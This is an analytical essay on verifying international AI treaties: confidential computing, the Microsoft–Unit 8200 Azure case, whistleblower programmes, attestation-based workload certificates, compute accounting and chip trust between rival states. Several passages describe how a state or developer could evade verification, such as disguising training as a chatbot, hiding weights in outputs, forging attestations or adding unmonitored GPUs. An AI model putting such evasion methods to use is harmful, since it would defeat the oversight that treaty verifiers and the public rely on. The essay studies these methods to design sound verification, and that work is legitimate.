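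In August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters had 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

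One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the data was. The unit wasn't supposed to tell them exactly, but the managers knew that it consisted of audio files and was too large for the military's own servers. Microsoft denied knowing that anyone was using its services to spy on civilians.

The company then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without accessing the ministry's data. These records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. In response, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith also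 thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

Covington finished its work without changing these findings, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the investigation never established exactly what the military had stored or how it used the data. The Guardian reported that the military appeared to have moved the data abroad after the story came out, so examining the servers later might not have helped. Microsoft has since announced an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

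None of these accounts mentions confidential computing. Microsoft's privacy commitments kept its investigators away from the data, and most of the evidence they used would still have been available in confidential mode. They could have seen the amount of data in storage, the invoices and the emails without access to a virtual machine's memory.

The case suggests that operators can act on business records alone. But they may miss violations without outside help, since Microsoft's first review found none and some of the journalists' sources came from the customer's side. A covert training run could be harder to spot from the same kinds of records, because thousands of GPUs have many ordinary uses.

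Loyalty also seems to have affected what Microsoft learned. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the May finding was understood to rest on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Senior executives later questioned whether those employees had hidden information out of loyalty to their country. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that some of the Microsoft engineers working with Unit 8200 had served in it. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft will change how it oversees employees with foreign security clearances.

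### When the operator and the customer are one organisation

Many AI developers run their own data centres, so the systems engineer and the researchers may have the same employer. With confidential mode off, that engineer is well placed to report a violation, because they work for the organisation responsible, like nearly everyone in Beri and Baker's sample, and can also read every server. Confidential mode can remove that access without anyone dismissing or reassigning them.

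Companies already use confidential computing to shut out their own staff for legitimate reasons. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Meta's promise that "not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read the messages its Private Processing system handles. A developer might also want to stop an employee from stealing a model's weights. The attestation report would look the same whether the company wanted to stop theft or whistleblowing.

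The barrier may be weaker in practice within one organisation. Infrastructure staff often help researchers fix failed training runs, and they may read the same internal messages or hear about the project at lunch. To keep them from learning about it, a company would also have to control these conversations.

However, a developer that ran its own data centre would be investigating itself, and nobody outside the organisation would have separate business records. When Microsoft investigated its customer, it could check its own accounts and cut off the service. A government that controlled both the developer and the data centre could also prosecute employees who talked. The best independent witnesses might then be the companies that supplied the chips, network equipment and electricity. They would know roughly how large the project was, but not whether it was training a model.

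### From suspicion to evidence

A suspicion can justify an inspection, but a state accused of breaking a treaty will probably demand stronger evidence. Whistleblowers also need a reason to think that someone will act, and doubts about this were a deterrent in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. A network engineer who could report only unusual traffic would have to persuade an investigator that the tip deserved attention.

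If the run was still going, a treaty verifier could check the engineer's report by measuring the traffic or the building's power use. But people may not report it in time. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. In the ongoing cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, whereas the 8,000-GPU run lasts only 30 days. Once the operator resets the GPUs, their memory is empty, so a late whistleblower would need to have kept records.

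Attestation reports could be useful records, because an outsider who received a leaked one could check its signatures without having to trust the leaker.

The customer's key holders are in the best position to supply this evidence. In NVIDIA's reference design, the organisation that releases model keys is also responsible for the expected measurements and the audit records of key releases. If the key service saved the original attestation reports, an insider could combine them with other files:

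| Leaked item | What an outsider could check | How the customer might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One server's CPU and GPU reports | Genuine chips signed them, and the virtual machine started from an image with a particular hash | It was a small, permitted test |
| Reports from all 1,000 servers | The same image started on servers with 8,000 different GPUs | The image contained a chatbot |
| The image itself | Its hash matches the reports, and its program trains models | The program had other functions, and the customer used only those |
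| Key-release log | The dates and machines agree with the operator's billing records | The leaker edited the log |

The whole collection would be much stronger evidence than any one item. A dishonest employee could start a training program on one server and obtain a genuine report, but would have trouble doing so unnoticed on 1,000 servers. The log needs separate support because it may be an ordinary file that its administrator can edit. A signed log, or a copy held by another company, would be harder to dispute.

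An insider might be able to help a treaty verifier without leaking the image. If the verifier already has the attestation reports but doesn't know what program the hash in them represents, the insider could say that it belongs to the training program. The verifier could then demand the file from the customer, who couldn't substitute a harmless chatbot image because its hash would be different. If the customer claimed to have lost the file, the verifier would still have a specific reason to investigate.

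This works only if the measurement covers the training program, which it doesn't when the customer uses a general-purpose image. A customer that planned to cheat would have a good reason to use one, although doing so would mean giving up some protection for its own model. The insider would then need other evidence, such as training logs, internal messages or saved checkpoints.

The reports are also only as reliable as the hardware that produces them. The DDRop attack showed that someone with physical access to a server can make a processor sign a false measurement, so an accused state could argue that the leaker had forged the evidence. That claim would be hard to believe if reports from 1,000 servers matched the operator's billing records and the building's electricity use.

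A whistleblower can also help explain technical evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software had an error. A manager's written instruction to load a different program would be much clearer evidence of cheating.

A key holder could leak the decryption key. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. Anyone with the key and a copy of the encrypted weights could examine the model, but could also misuse it or pass it on. Baker and colleagues would exclude transfers of models, data or code from protected whistleblowing unless a technical safeguard kept the contents confidential.

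### Whistleblower programmes under a treaty

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among six separate ways to verify an agreement on AI. These programmes don't need new chips, and many countries already use them to enforce other laws. Their main weakness is that they depend on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". A state could make them less effective by involving only a few carefully vetted people and keeping them under surveillance.

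Baker and colleagues also list who would probably know about different kinds of violation. If a known data centre was running undeclared work, as in the chatbot example, the list includes:

- researchers and engineers working on the project
- officials and managers who ordered or coordinated it
- anyone who helped fool the verification equipment
- staff who oversee or manage the computers.

Confidential mode mainly affects the last group. It would make little difference to people who could report a hidden data centre, such as construction workers, suppliers and finance staff, because they don't need to read a server's memory to know the building exists.

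Employees can help even if they don't know that a violation has taken place. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them check their employer's declarations about work they know well. In the chatbot example, the account manager could confirm how many GPUs the customer rented, and the network engineer could point out that the traffic looks wrong for a chatbot. Neither would have to read the customer's data, so a good programme would include the operator's staff even if they had no access to the workload.

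A government might monitor its employees' phones and computers, so reporting through an anonymous website wouldn't always be safe. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person visits to a building that the verifier controls. All employees would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't identify a whistleblower. The visits would probably have to focus on the most relevant people, since a company such as Amazon Web Services has around 100,000 employees. If confidential mode were in use, key holders and network engineers would deserve particular attention.

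*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible, estimates that states could set them up in less than a year, and proposes asylum for people who report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would extend asylum to their families, which could matter in a country that punishes relatives. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare secret frontier AI development a serious offence, even for people following a superior's orders.

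Some people might come forward without a reward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people working on secret training runs may fear the technology themselves. This is plausible, since at least 87% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives. But the sample includes only people who reported wrongdoing, so it can't show how many others shared their concerns but stayed silent. At least 57% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, which could be much worse if the accused is a government.

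Automation could make these programmes less effective. Baker and colleagues expect that AI may reduce the number of people needed to develop new models, though organisations may still need leaders and staff to build and maintain data centres. If a project had only a few researchers, a verifier would have to rely more on the operator's staff, who couldn't read the workload in confidential mode.

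## Could the same technology attest compliance with a treaty?

AI chips could produce a cryptographically signed record of what ran in a data centre. A treaty verifier could check this record from outside, without relying on anyone's willingness to talk, and the data centre could keep its models secret. Small versions of this already exist. But the record would cover only chips the verifier knows about, and researchers have repeatedly forged attestations from the processors it would depend on in current servers. No international agreement in force appears to use such records.

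### What a treaty verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Each party first declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. The treaty verifier must then confirm four claims.

| Claim | In the 8,000-GPU example | How a party might cheat |
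|---|---|---|
| The declared work really took place | The GPUs served the chatbot | Declare a chatbot and train a model |
| The declared work follows the rules | The chatbot's model passed the required safety tests | Declare the model honestly and hope nobody notices a missing approval |
| Declared clusters did nothing else | None of the 8,000 GPUs did other work on the side | Use some of the GPUs for a second, undeclared job |
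| There are no undeclared clusters | The customer has no secret data centre | Build one |

If all four claims are true, every large-scale use of AI chips follows the rules. A cheat has to get past the check on only one claim and will probably choose the weakest check. If three checks each had a 95% chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 30% chance, the whole system would catch a careful cheat only about 30% of the time.

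Features built into the chips could support the first three claims. Baker and colleagues consider secure boot essential, because a treaty could require system software that logs what a chip does, and secure boot would stop the operator from replacing that software. They consider confidential computing helpful but optional, and its main use would be to let a verifier test a model without being able to copy it. A treaty could therefore use the chips' signatures even if it banned the mode that hides workloads from operators.

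### Snapshots of the weights

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a system with three parts:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
- Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

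An inspector would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. The inspector would need only hashes for this step. The two sides would then check, without exposing the model, that retraining from the transcript would produce the weights in the snapshot. A snapshot with no matching transcript would suggest hidden training.

The sample can be small. If a hidden run used 800 of the 8,000 GPUs and the inspector checked 50 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 800 would be

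1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

This assumes that the hidden run lasted long enough for the firmware to save a snapshot of it. Shavit considers a cheater that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, so a high chance of detection could be enough to deter it.

Retraining is an imperfect check. GPU calculations don't always give the same result twice, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, and a developer might be able to invent a transcript that passes. A record signed during training would make this harder. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a computation was correct without trusted hardware, but Shavit judged in 2023 that they were too inefficient for large training runs.

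### A workload certificate, step by step

Suppose the customer openly declares that it is training the 70-billion-parameter model and wants to prove how it made it. A simple system of workload certificates could work like this:

1. The customer commits to its training program and data by giving the treaty verifier a hash of each. It mixes a secret random number *r* into the hash, c = H(r ‖ data), so that the verifier can't test guesses about the contents. If the customer later substituted different data, the hash wouldn't match.
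2. Each server starts from an image that the verifier has approved. The image contains a small logging program, and it measures the training program before running it.
3. Once an hour, the logging program records the hashes of the weights at the start and end of the hour, the commitments to the program and data, and the device numbers of the eight GPUs. It puts a hash of this record in the CPU's attestation report, which the hardware signs.
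4. Each record also includes the hash of the previous certificate, which links them into a chain.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and follows the chain from the random starting weights to the finished model.

In symbols, the certificate for hour *i* is

Cᵢ = Sign[H(Wᵢ₋₁), H(Wᵢ), c_program, c_data, GPU numbers, H(Cᵢ₋₁)],

where Wᵢ stands for the weights at the end of that hour. If the customer deleted the certificate for hour 200, the one for hour 201 would still contain its hash, and the verifier would see the gap.

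Over 30 days, 1,000 servers would produce 720,000 certificates, each covering eight GPU-hours. In this example every server holds a full copy of the weights and makes the same updates, so all 1,000 certificates for a given hour should contain the same weight hash. A server training a different model would produce a different hash. Producing the hashes would add little overhead. Each GPU would send its 17.5 GB share of the weights to the CPU once an hour, which takes about two seconds at the confidential-mode speed of 10 GB per second. The CPU could compute the hashes while training continued.

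The treaty verifier would then know that one continuous run had produced the model, and how many GPU-hours it took, without having seen the weights, the program or the data. It would not yet know whether the program and data followed the rules. To check this, the two sides could agree on a test program and run it inside a trusted execution environment. The test program would load the secret files, confirm that their hashes matched the certificates, and return only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology.

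A dishonest customer makes this much harder, because a cluster's inputs and outputs may not reveal what it is doing. A program could generate its own training text inside the cluster, so that no dataset arrived from outside. It could also hide newly trained weights in output that looked like a chatbot's answers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose having the system software examine the code and the movement of data inside the cluster, for example to look for the exchanges that combine gradients during training. They list recognising deliberately disguised workloads as an open research problem.

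A cheater could also secretly add unmonitored GPUs to a monitored cluster. To prevent this, the required software could refuse to exchange data with any chip that hadn't proved it was running the same software.

### Prototypes

Mithril Security, a confidential AI company, developed a limited version called AICert in 2023. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that the company built it after showing how someone could tamper with a language model and pass it on to unsuspecting users. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a security chip that records which software a machine loads. Mithril Security says the resulting certificate ties a model's weights to its training code and data, and that developers can store the certificate on a public ledger.

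The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported AICert. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* acknowledges that AICert can certify only that specific code ran on some data, and that someone else has to check what the code and data contain. AICert also requires trusting the cloud provider, which would be a problem for a treaty if the provider were suspected of violating it.

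Several later projects extend the idea:

- *VerifiableFL* (2024) applies it to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.
- *AIBoMGen* (2026) generates a "bill of materials" for a trained model. It is meant to improve on model cards, the descriptions that developers write themselves, which outsiders can't verify.
- PAL\*M, the research software that measures models and datasets inside a TDX virtual machine, also dates from 2026.
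- EQTY Lab, a start-up, worked with NVIDIA and Intel on software that issues certificates backed by their chips, according to a talk titled *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*.

Nobody appears to have tried any of these on a frontier training run. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, wrote in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (February 2025) that extending the protection to training on many accelerators was still under way. Wasil and colleagues note that chip-based reporting would need rules that bind the major hardware manufacturers, and that nobody has yet established how well some hardware-based methods work in practice.

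Existing law is less demanding. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to be able to supply information about their training data, including where it came from and how they filtered it. According to *VerifiableFL*, developers have so far responded with written documentation, and some open-source developers publish their code and data.

### Accounting for 5.76 million GPU-hours

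A customer could produce a perfect chain of certificates for one job and none at all for another. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to catch missing certificates:

- Each chip could keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates it has produced.
- Each chip could hold its certificates in memory along with a password that the treaty verifier supplied at startup. If the operator cut the power to erase the certificates, the password would disappear too.
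- Chips could limit their own performance unless they regularly received confirmation that the verifier had their certificates.
- The verifier could add up the computing time on all the certificates and compare it with the time available.

Adding up the time is compute accounting, which Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies, but with signed certificates in place of billing records. If the certificates account for 90% of the 5.76 million GPU-hours available, 576,000 are missing. At the speed assumed throughout this example, that is enough for

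576,000 × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations,

or roughly 1/120 of 10²⁶. An operator that ran the hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic might manage twice as much.

A gap of that size doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because machines break down, and operators keep spares and take time to bring new racks into use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's computing time in which 7% is idle. If the operator could show that 7% of its GPU-hours were idle, the unexplained part would shrink to 172,800 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A power meter could help test the claim, since idle GPUs draw much less electricity than busy ones.

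Dean and Larsen propose compute accounting without special chips. An AI company would log every workload with its GPU-hours, model and purpose, publish totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown in AI development, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In the 8,000-GPU example, 6% would be about 5 × 10²³ operations. The 6% figure comes from an argument about a proposed system, not a test, and it covers cheating by companies. A government could order a company to falsify its logs and could choose a friendly auditor. Workload certificates would be harder to fake, because the government would have to forge signatures or break the hardware behind them.

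If a chatbot's weight hash stayed the same all month, that would be good evidence that nobody was training the model on those GPUs, but someone could still use its answers to train another model elsewhere. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether each inference job feeds into training. A treaty verifier could also compare hashes of the answers with hashes of the data in later training runs, but a customer could defeat that by having another model paraphrase the answers first.

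### Why a small gap may matter more later

A gap of 8 × 10²³ operations is 0.8% of a 10²⁶ threshold, but 8% of the 10²⁵ regulatory threshold that Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June 2026. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

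The missing tenth is 1/12 of that lower threshold. It also adds up over time and across larger clusters:

| Cluster with a tenth of its GPU-hours missing | Operations unaccounted for | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 GPUs for 30 days | 8 × 10²³ | One-twelfth |
| 8,000 GPUs for a year | 1 × 10²⁵ | About equal |
| 100,000 GPUs for 30 days | 1 × 10²⁵ | About equal |
| 100,000 GPUs for a year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | About 13 times as much |

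Better algorithms would make each missing operation more useful. If the number of operations needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, then after a little over two years the 8 × 10²³ operations in the first row would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁵ today.

In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and noted that the figures include the later stages of training. This assessment seems right, with some qualifications. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less experienced developer probably couldn't get the same results from the same computing power. A hidden run would be especially useful to a developer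 that already had the best methods.

Certificates would also have to cover more than the main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of computing power to generate training text and to train smaller models with larger ones. Much of this work is inference and may happen on different servers. A treaty verifier who added up only the certificates marked "training" could seriously underestimate the compute used to develop a model.

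### Chips and rules that certificates can't cover

A GPU with confidential mode off could run ordinary software that produces no certificates. If the verifier knows that the GPU exists, it will notice that the GPU's hours are unaccounted for. The problem is harder with older chips that lack the necessary security features. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of these, and that governments might be unable to upgrade them or even find them all. A treaty could require owners to hand them over, seal them, or keep them in groups too small to train a large model.

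Certificates provide no information about undeclared chips. Limiting declarations to well-known AI companies would leave out a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would work best for new chips and would require cooperation from every country that makes them.

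Certificates alone also cannot verify compliance with rules about what a model can do. They can show which model a developer trained, and with how many operations, but not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what to do about them. Certificates could support those tests by proving that the model being tested is the one the developer declared.

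An AI company could also get signed certificates for some simple measurements of a model's ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers set limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A measured program could calculate the loss on an agreed set of texts and sign the result. But this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more capable without its loss changing.

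More complicated judgements would be hard to reduce to a signed number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A confidential test could have let METR publish a signed result without revealing the evidence behind it. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts would still disagree about what it meant even if a signature showed it was genuine.

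### Would rival states trust each other's chips?

A treaty between rivals needs evidence that both sides will believe even when it goes against their interests. A host country can tamper with the machines, and a chip designer's home country can pressure the designer, so an agreement between the United States and China would leave doubts about every likely combination of host and designer.

| Location of the data centre | Origin of the chips | Why the other side might doubt a certificate |
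|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | Washington could put pressure on both the operator and the chip designer |
| China | United States | Beijing could tamper with the servers |
| China | China | Beijing could put pressure on both the operator and the chip designer |

If a treaty relied on American chips in China, people there could still attack the servers' memory, despite Washington's influence over the chips' designers. China would also have reason to object, because it would have to run firmware that an American company could change.

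Baker and colleagues describe steps that could reduce this distrust. The two governments could revoke the designer's authority to approve firmware and give it to a body they both accept. They could work out together which measurements correct firmware should produce, instead of taking the designer's published values on trust. They could also strip a sample of the chips layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with an agreed design.

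Stripping a chip destroys it. If 1% of the 8,000 chips were altered, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At $30,000 each, those GPUs would cost $9 million, plus the cost of the microscope work. If the designer had put the same backdoor in every chip, inspectors would need to take apart only one, but they would have to recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors. They would also need the intended design, which NVIDIA would be reluctant to give to a foreign government.

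A jointly designed security component could be small enough for both sides to examine thoroughly, and open-source designs for one already exist. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would still have to confirm that the component controlled the rest of the chip and wasn't a decoy. Chip companies would then have to build it into new products. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so existing chips would probably stay in use for years.

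It is unclear whether Chinese accelerators offer anything equivalent to NVIDIA's confidential mode. Baker and colleagues include Huawei among the AI chip designers that had implemented or announced some form of confidential computing by 2025, citing a 2024 research paper, but this doesn't show that customers can use it on large clusters. There don't seem to be any independent tests of Huawei's version comparable to those on NVIDIA's GPUs, and a treaty verifier would need such tests before accepting signatures from Huawei's chips.

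### Options for confidential mode

Governments could leave confidential mode unregulated. This would suit chip makers, cloud companies and customers with valuable models. Bursell makes the industry's case that attestation can protect AI systems from tampering throughout their development. Keeping weights secret would also help a treaty, because limits on training achieve less if a country can steal a finished model. But the verifier would get evidence about the workload only from customers who volunteered it, and would otherwise have to rely on business records, network traffic, power use and whistleblowers.

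A treaty could instead ban or restrict confidential computing in large clusters. Few people, if any, seem to advocate this as a general policy. Baker and colleagues mention running clusters without it as one way to make network traffic readable to monitoring devices, but they also value it for confidential testing. A ban would restore the operator's ability to inspect memory, which could help if the operator were independent of the customer and willing to report what it found. If the same government controlled both operator and customer, a ban would expose trade secrets and personal data to the operator's staff without giving the treaty verifier any information. Customers could also encrypt their network traffic in software despite a ban.

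A third approach would allow the mode but require large clusters to produce measurements that the treaty verifier can interpret. Shavit was an early proponent of similar logging, and Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute have promoted certificates for AI regulation more generally. Of these policies, only this one could identify the program and model while keeping both secret. But it depends on hardware security that doesn't yet exist. It would also be a problem for researchers, who change their training code constantly, because every change produces a new hash and the verifier couldn't approve each version by hand. The verifier would probably have to approve a fixed logging program and use automated tests to check the code that ran on top of it.

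The remaining approach is to rely mainly on devices outside the chips. Kimpson and colleagues favour power meters because other methods require trust in hardware that the operator controls or in the operator's staff. Both sides could build a simple meter together, examine it thoroughly and add it to existing data centres. The meter could reveal a large training run but couldn't identify the model.

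Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between servers, could reveal more. In the training example, each server sends about 80 GB per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 12.5 seconds, so a tap would have to record a small sample. Even one part in a thousand would come to about 7 TB a day per server. With confidential mode on, the sample would also be encrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest that the customer could disclose the keys only to a computer that the customer supervises. Under another proposal, the taps themselves would encrypt traffic between servers, which could restore some of the protection lost by turning confidential mode off.

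Both sides would need to trust the computer that analysed the samples. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster with chips that the treaty verifier supplies and guards. The host would control the room around it, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out. The host would also worry that the taps could spy on its models or sabotage its data centre. The two governments could reduce that risk by using simple, identical taps and letting each side take apart a random selection of them.

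External devices look like the better starting point for an agreement in the next few years. They don't require new AI chips, and a meter is much easier to inspect than an H100. Certificates would become more useful later, if designers built chips with security components that both sides had examined. Baker and colleagues suggest eventually using both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

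### Who would control the switch?

Certificates record what a chip has done. Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working properly unless they regularly received a licence. Baker and colleagues point out that this would deal with secret data centres, because the chips inside would soon become useless. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down a rival's data centres during a crisis. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the host issue its own licences while the verifier only watched.

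Even a system that couldn't switch anything off would concentrate power. The organisation that approved software images could delay a competitor's research or favour established companies. The declarations would be an obvious target for spies, because they would show which companies and governments had the most computing power and what they were doing with it. Voluntary disclosure is less intrusive and gives no one the power to switch anything off, but a company can stop disclosing whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, presents a voluntary breakdown of how the company uses its computing power and describes plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems.

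The proposals protect ordinary users by covering only very large clusters. Shavit rejects enforcement on personal computers as ethically unacceptable because it would require surveillance of individual citizens. More efficient algorithms will make that boundary harder to keep, since the compute limit would have to fall. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 GPUs. A limit of 10²⁵ would cover clusters of about 3,200 GPUs, and a limit of 10²⁴ would cover clusters of about 320. Many universities and medium-sized companies could own a cluster of 320 GPUs, which fits in 40 servers.
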